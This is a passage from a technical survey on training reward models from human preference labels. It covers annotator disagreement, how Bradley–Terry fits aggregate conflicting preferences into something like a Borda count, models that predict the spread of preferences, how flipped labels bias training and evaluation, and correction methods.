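Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. But they assigned the causes themselves and agreed with each other only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also didn't ask anyone to judge a pair twice, so some annotators who disagreed over length might have chosen differently on another day.

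### Confident scores for contested pairs

The researchers then tested whether reward models notice when people disagree. They trained Bradley–Terry models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, some on the majority's label for each pair and some on every annotator's label. For each test pair, they recorded the probability the model gave to whichever answer it scored higher. These are the averages for MultiPref:

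| Test pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a preference | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 |
| Contested | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 |

A calibrated model would be much less confident on contested pairs than on agreed ones. These models were about equally confident on both. Training on all the labels made them less confident on both groups without separating them. The HelpSteer2 models did slightly better, with confidence of 0.722 on contested pairs and 0.751 on agreed ones after training on majority labels.

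The Bradley–Terry formula can represent a split vote on a pair exactly, so it doesn't force this result. The models did give smaller score differences to ties, but they failed to learn which pairs of answers divide people.

Language models that act as judges have the same fault. Zhang and colleagues found that one judge picked a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's contested pairs and 73.1% of its agreed ones. In WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language model to score answers, they found 21 prompts on which some models complied and others refused. The WildBench judge favoured compliance every time. A model designed to refuse whenever a sizeable minority would object will therefore have a lower win rate.

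### How a single score combines preferences

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a Bradley–Terry fit does with conflicting labels. They call anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input "hidden context". The annotator's identity is one example, and the instructions they received are another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if developers compare every pair of answers equally often, the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against a randomly drawn rival:

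$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of research on combining preferences, give a short proof. When the training loss is at its minimum, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))\big] = \mathrm{Borda}(y)$$

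The left side rises with the answer's score, so an answer that wins more often on average must have a higher score.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A beats each rival 60 to 40, but B has the highest average win rate because everyone prefers it to C. Solving the equations above gives B a score about 0.31 higher than A's, and A a score about 1.24 higher than C's. The fitted model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. With β at 0.1, ideal tuning would multiply the language model's odds of producing B rather than A by about 21.

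Every label in this example is correct, and more data would not change the result. The fitted model also falls short of the best possible reward accuracy. If each pair appears equally often, the model's order matches 66.7% of individual labels, while the order A, B, C would match 73.3%. The loss function can therefore cause a shortfall in reward accuracy even when training works perfectly.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of Borda-like rules, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head. If developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, the result is a different rule, which Halpern and colleagues identify as the Copeland rule. It ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. Here A wins both of its contests, B wins one and C wins none, so the model puts A first. Merging the labels,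 which may look like routine cleaning, therefore determines which answer comes first in this example.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60% group falsely ranked B last, B's average would drop to 0.4 and the group's favourite would win.

### The order depends on the comparisons

If developers had compared only A and B, A would have come first. Adding C, which everyone considers worse than B, reverses the order, but only if C appears often enough. If developers draw both answers in each pair at random from a pool in which A and B are equally common, C must make up more than a fifth of the pool for B to come first. Two developers could therefore ask the same people about the same three answers and rank A and B in opposite orders because they included C at different rates.

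Adding a copy of an answer can change which answer ranks first, a practical problem because language models tend to produce many versions of the same answer. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) constructs a population of three groups in which majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The values it gives imply average win rates of 0.545 for X, 0.500 for Y and 0.455 for Z. Adding a copy of Z puts Y first, with 0.546 to X's 0.514, although nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that are very similar to many others. Developers would still have to decide how to measure similarity.

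*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) notes that the Borda and Bradley–Terry rankings may also differ when only some pairs are compared, even if the Bradley–Terry assumption holds. For example, an answer compared only with weak answers will have a high win rate, but a Bradley–Terry fit corrects for their weakness.

The proof also assumes that the model can give each answer any score, independently of the others, but a real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, training can rank one answer above another even though every annotator prefers the second. The loss is lowest when the weights fit most of the comparisons, and a pair on which all annotators agree may have little influence on the weights.

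### What win rates leave out

A comparison doesn't record how much the choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users each lose one point of value from seeing this information and the other 20% each gain twenty. Including it gives users an average gain of 3.2 points, yet the labels favor leaving it out by 4 to 1. The labels would be the same if the 20% barely cared about it.

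Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average value from comparisons alone. They also show that a Bradley–Terry fit generally does recover that ranking if people's departures from the average value follow the same random pattern for every answer.

In one simulation where the pattern varied, the researchers numbered options from 0 to 1. Each option was worth its own number, except that options from 0.8 upwards were worth either double their number or nothing, with equal chance. The option at 1 had the highest average value, but its average win rate was about 0.55. Options just below 0.8 had the highest average win rate, about 0.9. The fitted scores closely followed the win rates.

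### Predicting a spread instead of one score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should predict a range of values for each answer. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation *s*, and assumes that values follow a normal distribution. The chance of preferring one answer is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version assigns a probability to each of several fixed values.

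They tested both on HH-RLHF, where a model trained on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness labels has no information about which instruction applied. They measured hidden context with *r*², the share of the variation in value that the answers themselves explain. It was 0.89 for a mean-and-spread model trained on the helpfulness data and 0.77 for one trained on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for one trained on the combined data. The models had therefore detected the conflict between the two sets of labels without any input identifying it. However, *r*² requires careful interpretation, because adding a constant to every score under one prompt can change it without affecting any predicted label.

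The researchers also used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. The version with fixed values did so 32.1% of the time when they scored each answer by its predicted average, but 13.4% when they used the bottom 1% of its predicted range. Its accuracy on helpfulness labels was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. Scoring answers by their worst plausible value favours those that few people would strongly reject, which is useful for safety but deliberately departs from the average preference.

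Zhang and colleagues tested whether a predicted spread can identify which pairs annotators disagree on. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a model rates a random pair annotators disagree on as more divisive than a random pair they agree on. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | Reward accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 0.482 |
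| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, Zhang and colleagues' loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 0.582 |

Unlike the earlier loss, Zhang and colleagues' loss uses ties and distinguishes slight from strong preferences. Their best result on HelpSteer2, 0.648, came from a model that predicts how many annotators would give an answer each score from 1 to 5. These models detect disagreement better than chance, but not well enough to replace asking several people.

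The mean and the spread share an arbitrary scale, which *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* sets using the extra threshold labels described in the first section. Small Bradley–Terry models trained on MultiPref reached 71.7% accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Adding a spread without the extra labels raised accuracy only to 73.2%, while adding both raised it to between 78.4% and 82.1%.

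The labels may explain much of that gain. They came from Skywork, an existing reward model, or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges, so they added information about which answers were good that none of the competing models received. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref scored 59.3% and one of the DeepSeek-labelled versions scored 58.2%. Accuracy on these benchmarks also doesn't show whether the predicted spread matches real disagreement. The best evidence for that is a simulation in which the method recovered a known spread.

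A normal distribution has only one peak, so if half of people love an answer and half hate it, the distribution describes the answer as mediocre with a wide spread. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead predicts a probability for each rating on a fixed scale, which allows two peaks. The chance that someone prefers one answer to another is then the chance that the first answer's rating is higher. The paper's largest model averaged 73.1% across four reward-model benchmarks, a smaller one averaged 74.2%, and GPT-4o averaged 71.3%. These scores again measure accuracy, not how well the models fit people's disagreements.

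### Checking predictions against the vote

Reward accuracy treats a 51% majority and a unanimous vote alike. A better test compares the model's predicted probability for each answer with the share of annotators who chose it.

Common calibration measures can't show whether a model matches the split among annotators if they use majority labels. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) gives the example of a question on which people split 62%, 25% and 13%. A model that correctly predicts 62% for the top answer counts as underconfident, because the majority label puts that answer at 100%. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) makes the same criticism and recommends calibrating on the full set of annotators' labels where they exist.

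Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, define a version for preference pairs. They train several reward models, let each one vote for the answer it scores higher, and compare the weighted vote $\hat p$ with the share of annotators *p* who prefer that answer:

$$\text{error} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p)^2\big]$$

On four datasets, groups of only two to four models had a lower error than any single model that casts all-or-nothing votes. But a Bradley–Terry model's score difference can also be read as a probability. When annotators split 3 to 1 on a pair, an all-or-nothing vote has an error of 0.0625, while the right score difference predicts the split exactly. The researchers justify using all-or-nothing votes by arguing that a tuned policy mostly follows the order of the rewards. If so, their measure is more informative about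 what a set of tuned policies would do than about what a single score can express.

Vote shares from a few annotators are imprecise, so even a model that predicted the true share exactly would have an average squared error of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* when tested against *n* annotators. For a 3 to 1 pair with four annotators, that is 0.047, not far below the 0.0625 of the all-or-nothing vote. This extra error is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but it makes a good model's absolute score look bad.

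A calibration score may also improve only because a model has become less confident. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) studied comments that five annotators had rated for the severity of cyberbullying. A model trained on majority labels had an error of 0.294 on a similar squared measure. Adjusting its confidence, without retraining it or using the individual votes, cut the error to 0.182, and a more flexible adjustment cut it to 0.164. The same fix would help Zhang and colleagues' overconfident models, but it wouldn't help identify which pairs are contested. It is therefore best to report calibration with a measure such as AUROC.

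### Accuracy for each group and person

In the example with three answers, the order A, B, C matches more labels overall than the Bradley–Terry order B, A, C. It matches every label from the 60% group but only a third from the 40% group, while the Bradley–Terry order matches two thirds of the labels from each group. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, so researchers who know which annotator gave each label should report accuracy separately for each annotator.

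The groups needn't be demographic. On HH-RLHF, Siththaranjan and colleagues' standard model predicted 72.6% of helpfulness labels when trained only on helpfulness labels, and 68.2% when trained on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data. Halpern and colleagues note that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, which limits what any breakdown by age or country can show.

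Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, try to measure accuracy for individuals. Their benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of points that this user wanted covered. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that covered the points and another that avoided them. Reward models had to pick the one that covered them without seeing anything about the user. Gemini-3-Flash itself did best, scoring 72.4% to 75.9% across three subject areas. Given the list of points, it scored 97.8% to 99.1%.

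The model that scored 75.9% had no information about the person, so its score doesn't measure how well it recognises personal taste. If the two answers differed only in personal appeal, it should have scored about 50%. Ma and colleagues attribute the excess to points that most people would want covered. General quality may also have contributed, since human checkers rated the preferred answers 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30 to 4.55. A simple classifier given only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of" could pick the preferred answer up to 65% of the time, although rewriting all the answers barely changed the reward models' scores.

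A stricter test would show the same two answers to pairs of users with opposite preferences. If each answer had a single score, the scores could match only one user in each pair, so a model could exceed 50% accuracy only by using information about the user.

Ma and colleagues tested whether such information helps. Pasting a user's past questions into the prompt made standard reward models less accurate on average. Training a separate model to predict the user's points from those questions and passing on its predictions worked better. For reward models trained for personalization, adding a description of the user improved 12 of 15 results with an 8-billion-parameter model but only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one.

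### Is the average a reasonable target?

Researchers who want to keep the disagreement in the data argue that it contains information developers need. Developers who know that a prompt divides people because it is unclear can train the policy to ask what the user meant. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) recommends labels that record the full vote where preferences are subjective, and notes that such labels have improved predictions in several settings. The variance-aware experiments offer mixed support. Bradley–Terry models trained on MultiPref's vote shares had a lower squared error on PPE-P than those trained on majority labels (0.236 against 0.295), but they were less accurate on RewardBench (71.7% against 75.9%).

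One argument for using an average is that a policy usually has to give one answer. In the three-answer example, the Bradley–Terry fit chooses B, which nobody ranks last, while majority labels lead to A, which 40% of people rank last. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues say Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over polarizing ones, though critics reply that this rewards blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving full weight to the strongest feelings could be dangerous if the people who hold them are extreme.

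Developers who keep the disagreement still have to choose how to answer. A perfectly calibrated pair of reward models for this example would give 60% of the weight to the ranking A, B, C and 40% to B, C, A. If developers picked a policy at random in those proportions for each request, the smaller group would get their least favourite answer 60% of the time. Another proposal, the maximal lottery, chooses a mix of answers that no other mix beats in majority comparisons. It varies its answer when majority preferences form a cycle, as with X, Y and Z, but here it would always choose A.

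Whether averaging works depends on why annotators disagree. It makes sense when some of them have missed an error, and it does little harm when everyone would accept the compromise. It works badly for preferences about length or technical depth, where a policy could give different users different answers. For highly contested issues, Halpern and colleagues themselves suggest that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reproducing the split.

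An even split among annotators can mean that nobody cares or that two groups care intensely. Current datasets often make it impossible to tell which, because one comparison per person looks the same in both cases. The survey cites proofs that two comparisons from each annotator can be enough to distinguish them, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. Developers would have to record which labels came from the same person.

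## How wrong labels affect learning and testing

The example with answers A, B and C assumed that every annotator marked the answer they preferred. Real annotators sometimes misread, click the wrong button or overlook a fault they would have cared about. In the simplest model of these mistakes, every label has the same probability *e* of being wrong, regardless of the prompt and the answers. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses this model, as does much later work.

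### Random flips

Suppose a share *p* of annotators prefers the first answer. A label favours it either when the annotator prefers it and the label is right, or when the annotator prefers the other answer and the label is wrong:

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

Flips move every preference closer to an even split. As long as *e* is below one half, *p′* is above one half whenever *p* is, so the same answer is still preferred. When *e* is one half, the labels contain no information about which answer is preferred, and when it is higher, they tend to favour the less preferred answer.

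If nine in ten annotators prefer one of two answers and one label in five is wrong, that answer is preferred in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 74% of the labels. The log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.05. A reward model fitted to many such labels would order the answers correctly but give them less than half the right score difference.

A smaller difference can still change which answer the policy is more likely to write. In the earlier example, the reference model is 20 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the preferred one, and β is 0.5. Ideal tuning on clean labels multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by 81, which makes it the more likely of the two. With the noisy labels the factor is only about 8, so the rejected answer remains more likely.

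Random flips can reverse the order of two answers that nobody compared directly, because they shrink large score differences proportionally more than small ones. Suppose X beats Z 95% of the time, Y beats W 80% of the time, and W beats Z 80% of the time. In the true scores, X is 2.94 above Z and Y is 2.77 above Z, so X ranks higher. After 20% of the labels are flipped, X is 1.21 above Z and Y is about 1.5 above Z, so Y ranks higher.

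### Errors that depend on the answers

Annotators rarely make mistakes equally often in both directions. Suppose 60% of annotators would prefer the shorter of two answers if they read both carefully. They mark the longer one by mistake 30% of the time, while the other 40% of annotators mistakenly mark the shorter one only 5% of the time. The shorter answer then gets 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 44% of the labels and loses, although the overall error rate is still 20%.

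A confident style can have the same effect as length. Difficulty can also reverse the order. If most annotators miss the same subtle error, the flip rate on that pair is above one half, even if it is low across the dataset. More labels don't help in any of these cases. Because the errors follow a pattern, a reward model can learn them.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested training methods on data where the probability that a pair's label was flipped depended on the pair's features, including length. As more labels were flipped, the accuracy of the implicit reward fell sharply for every existing method. It fell fastest for DPO and for SimPO, a variant that needs no reference model, while methods designed for noisy labels did moderately better. The paper's own method learns to predict which labels are flipped, and it clearly separated flipped from unflipped pairs. But the researchers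 had created the flips themselves, so they knew which features mattered.

### What wrong labels do to a test

Wrong labels in a test set usually make a good model look worse than it is. Suppose each pair has one right answer and a model picks it in a share *a* of pairs. Its choice matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If 25% of test labels are flipped, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%, and a perfect model scores 75%. At this flip rate, a true ten-point lead between models shrinks to five. If the flip rate *e* were known, subtracting it from the measured accuracy and dividing by 1 − 2*e* would give the true accuracy.

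All this assumes that the model's errors are independent of the errors in the labels. Otherwise, the same model could score anywhere from 65%, if it is right on every mislabelled pair, to 85%, if it errs only on mislabelled pairs. The score is more likely to be above 70% than below it when the training and test labels come from the same annotators, because the model may have learned their mistakes. A model that reproduced all their mistakes would score 100% but be right on only 75% of pairs.

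### Ceilings from repeated labels

Nobody observes *e* directly, but a second label on each pair helps. If two labels err independently at rate *e*, they agree with probability *c* = (1 − *e*)² + *e*². Solving for the best accuracy any model could reach gives

$$1-e = \frac{1+\sqrt{2c-1}}{2}$$

As with repeated choices, this is the highest value the ceiling can take. The ceiling can be as low as *c* if some pairs are certain and the rest are coin flips. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites 73% agreement between annotators on general instructions, which puts the ceiling between 73% and 84%.

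The two labels have to come from comparable people. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 participants, who agreed with HH-RLHF's labels only 56.1% of the time. That would imply a ceiling of at most 67%, yet Siththaranjan and colleagues' standard reward model matched 72.6% of the dataset's helpfulness labels. The new participants probably judged less carefully than the original workers, or by different standards.

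A ceiling also doesn't show how many labels are mistakes. Three quite different groups of annotators would all give an answer 74% of the labels:

| Annotators who prefer the answer | Flip rate | Labels for the answer | How often one annotator's two labels agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 0% | 74% | 100% |
| 90% | 20% | 74% | 68% |
| 100% | 26% | 74% | 62% |

With one label per pair, a researcher can't tell a weak preference from an error. Even a thousand labels from different people would establish only the 74%. Asking the same people twice separates the groups, as the last column shows, provided their preferences are firm and they don't repeat their mistakes. A researcher can also include some pairs with an obvious answer and count the wrong labels, though annotators probably make fewer mistakes on those pairs.

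### Experiments with deliberate flips

Researchers can also flip known shares of the labels and measure the effect. Shen and colleagues did this in 2024 with four datasets and reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters, all small and old by now. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy. The paper calls all four datasets extremely noise invariant, but this overstates the result for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on HH-RLHF, which kept only 78.9%.

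Predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as flips increased, as expected from the formula. On UltraFeedback, the calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 with 30% flips, presumably because the original model had been overconfident. The probabilities approached 0.5 with fewer flips for HH-RLHF than for most of the other datasets, and Shen and colleagues suggest that its labels were noisier to begin with. This is plausible because random flips compound existing errors. If 25% of labels are already wrong, flipping 30% of all labels at random brings the share of wrong labels to 40%.

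Wu repeated the experiment on HH-RLHF with an 86-million-parameter model and a 2-billion-parameter one. For the smaller model, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, and accuracy was still above 61% at 30% flips. The average score difference was much more sensitive, halving at 16.3% flips for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger. A perfect fit to the noisy frequencies would halve every difference by 25% flips at the latest, so the larger model's average difference shrank more slowly than a perfect fit would predict. Wu suggests that the larger model's greater capacity may explain this.

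Wu then flipped 30% of the labels, choosing pairs by their score difference. Flipping the pairs with the largest differences had little effect on the model, while flipping those with the smallest nearly eliminated the signal. This is surprising because flipping the labels of an evenly split pair changes nothing on average. Wu attributes the result to close pairs contributing disproportionately to what the model learns. If so, a small score difference in a trained model doesn't mean that people were evenly split.

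The scores from a model trained with half the labels flipped correlated with answer length at 0.39, even though they should have been meaningless. When this model was used to choose the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers, its own scores kept rising as the number of answers grew, but the model trained on unflipped labels scored the chosen answers no higher.

Statistical tests can detect when as few as 10% of labels are flipped, but they require several trained models or a reference model known to be clean, and developers seldom have either. Large errors can therefore go unnoticed. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that people found only by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

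### Estimates of noise in real datasets

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, cite a usual range of 20% to 40% noisy pairs. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, give separate estimates for five datasets:

| Dataset | Samples | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1.44% |
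| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | 355,456 | 47.77% |

These figures come from Cleanlab, a program that compares each label with the prediction of a classifier that wasn't trained on that label. When the classifier is confident in a different label, Cleanlab flags the sample. The estimate is the share of samples flagged. No person checked whether the flagged labels were wrong.

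The two highest figures can't be rates of random error. If 39% of HH-RLHF's labels were random flips, no model could match more than 61% of them, but Siththaranjan and colleagues reached 72.6% on the helpfulness part. If 48% of SHP's labels were random flips, the dataset would contain almost no signal, but a model that Pukdee and colleagues trained on SHP ordered 78.4% of UltraFeedback's test pairs correctly.

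A likelier explanation is that Pan and colleagues work with single answers, not pairs. HH-RLHF doesn't rate answers individually, so an answer's only label is whether it was preferred to the other answer in its pair, which the classifier doesn't see. Suppose the quality of answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the better answer always wins. An answer of quality 0.6 then loses 40% of its comparisons. Across all answers, even the best classifier that sees one at a time would mispredict 25% of the labels, although every label is correct.

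The problem gets worse when the two answers are alike, and Shen and colleagues found far more similar pairs in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback. In SHP, whether a comment wins also depends on which comment it is compared with, and its vote total depends on how many people read the thread. The classifier can't learn either of these factors from the comment's text.

The low estimates need as much caution. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF contain ratings of single answers, which makes their labels easier to predict from one answer, but predictable labels can still be wrong. If annotators always favoured confident falsehoods, the classifier would learn to do the same, and Cleanlab would not flag the errors. Pan and colleagues nevertheless treat the low figures as evidence that these three datasets can serve as ground truth. The estimates mostly measure how well a classifier can predict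 labels from single answers, and are a poor guide to how often annotators made mistakes.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If developers knew the flip rate, they could correct for it during training. Let ℓ be the DPO loss for a pair as labelled and ℓ<sub>rev</sub> the loss with the label reversed. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues propose

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{corrected}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell - e\,\ell_{\mathrm{rev}}}{1-2e}$$

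This works because the corrected loss, averaged over the possible flips of one pair, equals the loss for the true label. The label is right with probability 1 − *e* and reversed with probability *e*, so the loss for the true label gets a total weight of ((1 − *e*)² − *e*²)/(1 − 2*e*), which equals 1, and the two terms for the false label cancel. On average, training on noisy labels with this correction therefore minimizes the same loss as training on clean ones. The same correction works for a reward model.

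Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds imply that when a fraction *e* of the labels are flipped, matching the accuracy of clean labels takes roughly 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many pairs. That is about 3 times as many at 20% flips and 25 times as many at 40%.

An older alternative, conservative DPO, adds *e*ℓ<sub>rev</sub> instead of subtracting it as the corrected loss does, and doesn't divide by 1 − 2*e*. This discourages extreme scores, but it further shrinks score differences that the wrong labels have already shrunk. In the example where 74% of labels favor one response, the best fit under conservative DPO has a difference of 0.59, compared with 1.05 under ordinary DPO and a true difference of 2.20.

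Ray Chowdhury and colleagues compared the methods by tuning GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They flipped 40% of the labels and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. After 1,000 steps, the corrected loss gave an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. On the flipped labels, ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. The conditions were ideal for the correction, because the researchers flipped the labels at random and knew the rate.

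On real data, developers have to guess the rate of flipped labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the rate that gives the best results on validation data. This can work even with noisy validation labels if the flips are random, because random flips shrink the gaps between models' scores without changing their order. But if the flips favour long answers, the best-scoring rate may be the one whose model best reproduces that bias.

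Overestimating the share of wrong labels also causes problems. If nine in ten people prefer an answer and 10% of labels are wrong, the answer wins 82% of the labels. But if a developer assumes that 20% are wrong, the model allows no answer to win more than 80%. The corrected loss then has no minimum and keeps falling as the score difference grows. The same happens even when the assumed rate is correct, if each pair has only one label and the network is flexible enough to fit each pair separately. On every pair whose label is wrong, the loss also pushes harder in the wrong direction than DPO does, so the correct labels must outweigh this effect.

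Wang and colleagues start from the same flip model but reverse its effect on the score difference. If a reward model fitted to noisy labels gives a difference Δ, the true difference is

$$\Delta^* = \log\frac{e^{\Delta}-k}{1-k\,e^{\Delta}}, \qquad k=\frac{\text{flip rate}}{1-\text{flip rate}}$$

where e<sup>Δ</sup> is the exponential function. With 20% flips, *k* is 0.25, and the formula turns 1.05 back into 2.20. To train a model on the true difference directly, they use the loss

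$$-\log\frac{e^{\Delta^*}+k}{e^{\Delta^*}+1}$$

Apart from a constant, this is the likelihood of the noisy labels, which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues wrote down but did not use because its average differs from the clean loss. Its minimum is still in the right place. Its gradient is almost zero for pairs that the model ranks firmly against the label, which protects the model from wrong labels but could also preserve a firm mistake from early in training.

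Wang and colleagues criticize the earlier correction for needing a precise flip rate and prove that theirs still finds the right solution if the assumed rate is too high. The proof assumes that every pair has a definite right answer. When people really disagree, assuming too high a rate exaggerates the majority's preference. If 74% of people prefer an answer and no label is wrong, assuming that 20% of labels are flipped turns this into a 90% preference.

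Pan and colleagues leave out labels that conflict with those of similar answers, rather than correcting the loss. With 20% of HelpSteer's training labels flipped, this raised the share of variation in unflipped test labels that the model explained from 8.7% to 30.8%. They acknowledge that the method may fail when errors follow a consistent pattern. It could also discard the honest labels of people with unusual tastes.

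### Graded labels

Asking annotators how much better an answer is could help distinguish weak preferences from mistakes. If people slightly prefer one answer, annotators who choose the other should mostly rate it "slightly better". A rating of "much better" for that other answer looks more like a mistake, or like the choice of someone with very different tastes.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, train reward models on such grades with ordered logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The model learns a set of thresholds ζ along with the scores, and the chance of a grade *z* no higher than *k* is

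$$P(z \le k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - \Delta)$$

where Δ is again the score difference. Earlier methods also used grades, but their developers had to decide by hand how much more "much better" should count than "slightly better".

The training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which use seven grades. With Llama-3.1-8B and HelpSteer2, the best version averaged 84.3% on RewardBench, compared with 80.2% for the best earlier method. With Zephyr-7B as the base model, it scored 76.8%, lower than an earlier method's 80.7%. On 448 held-out pairs, the Llama version predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time.

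The Llama model also made fewer errors on RewardBench than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model (282 against 433), and the average score difference in those errors was smaller (0.50 against 3.83). The reduction in errors is solid evidence of improvement, but the smaller score differences are harder to interpret because the two models' scores may be on different scales.

Grades make training robust to some kinds of noise. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted every label by one grade, RewardBench results hardly changed, because the thresholds adjusted. Replacing 25% of the labels with random grades did no harm either, but this reversed only about 11% of the labels, because a random grade often favours the same answer as the original. Neither test shows whether grades can identify individual mistakes. Testing that would require pairs for which researchers know both the grade and the annotator's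 considered preference.

### Response times

People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use a model from psychology in which evidence builds up at a rate equal to the score difference, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a boundary for one answer or the other. If a choice *z* counts as +1 or −1 and *t* is the time it takes, the averages over many annotators with the same preferences give the difference:

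$$\Delta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[t]}$$

In theory, response times could separate the groups that labels alone cannot. The model's formula for *t* gives an average time of 0.18 units for a true difference of 2.20, and 0.23 for a difference of 1.05. If an answer wins 74% of the labels but people choose as quickly as they would with a 90% preference, some labels were probably flipped after the decision. Mistakes made during the decision, such as misreading, would also affect the times and would be harder to detect.

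Sun and colleagues tested whether response times help a model predict the choices of people unlike those in its training data. In a simulation, adding response times raised a small GPT-2 model's accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5%. On 42 people's real choices between foods, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 70.5% when the model saw 16 earlier choices. They did not test choices between language-model answers, and they acknowledge that response times may be difficult to measure reliably. An annotator who compares two long answers spends much of the time reading, so researchers would first have to separate reading time from decision time.

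## What reward models learn in place of the preference

Even accurate labels record only which answer people chose, not why. Training therefore teaches a reward model to rely on any feature that helps predict the choice, including features that did not influence it. Suppose annotators always choose the more accurate of two answers, and the more accurate answer is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. A reward model that only counted words would predict 80% of the labels correctly. It would do equally well on held-out pairs from the same dataset, where the more accurate answer is longer just as often.

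The link between length and preference may not hold in other datasets. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) counted how often the preferred answer is the longer one in six datasets. It is longer 59% of the time in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, but only 34% of the time in RAIL, a dataset about harmful answers. Always choosing the longer answer would therefore beat guessing on the HH-RLHF data but do much worse than guessing on RAIL.

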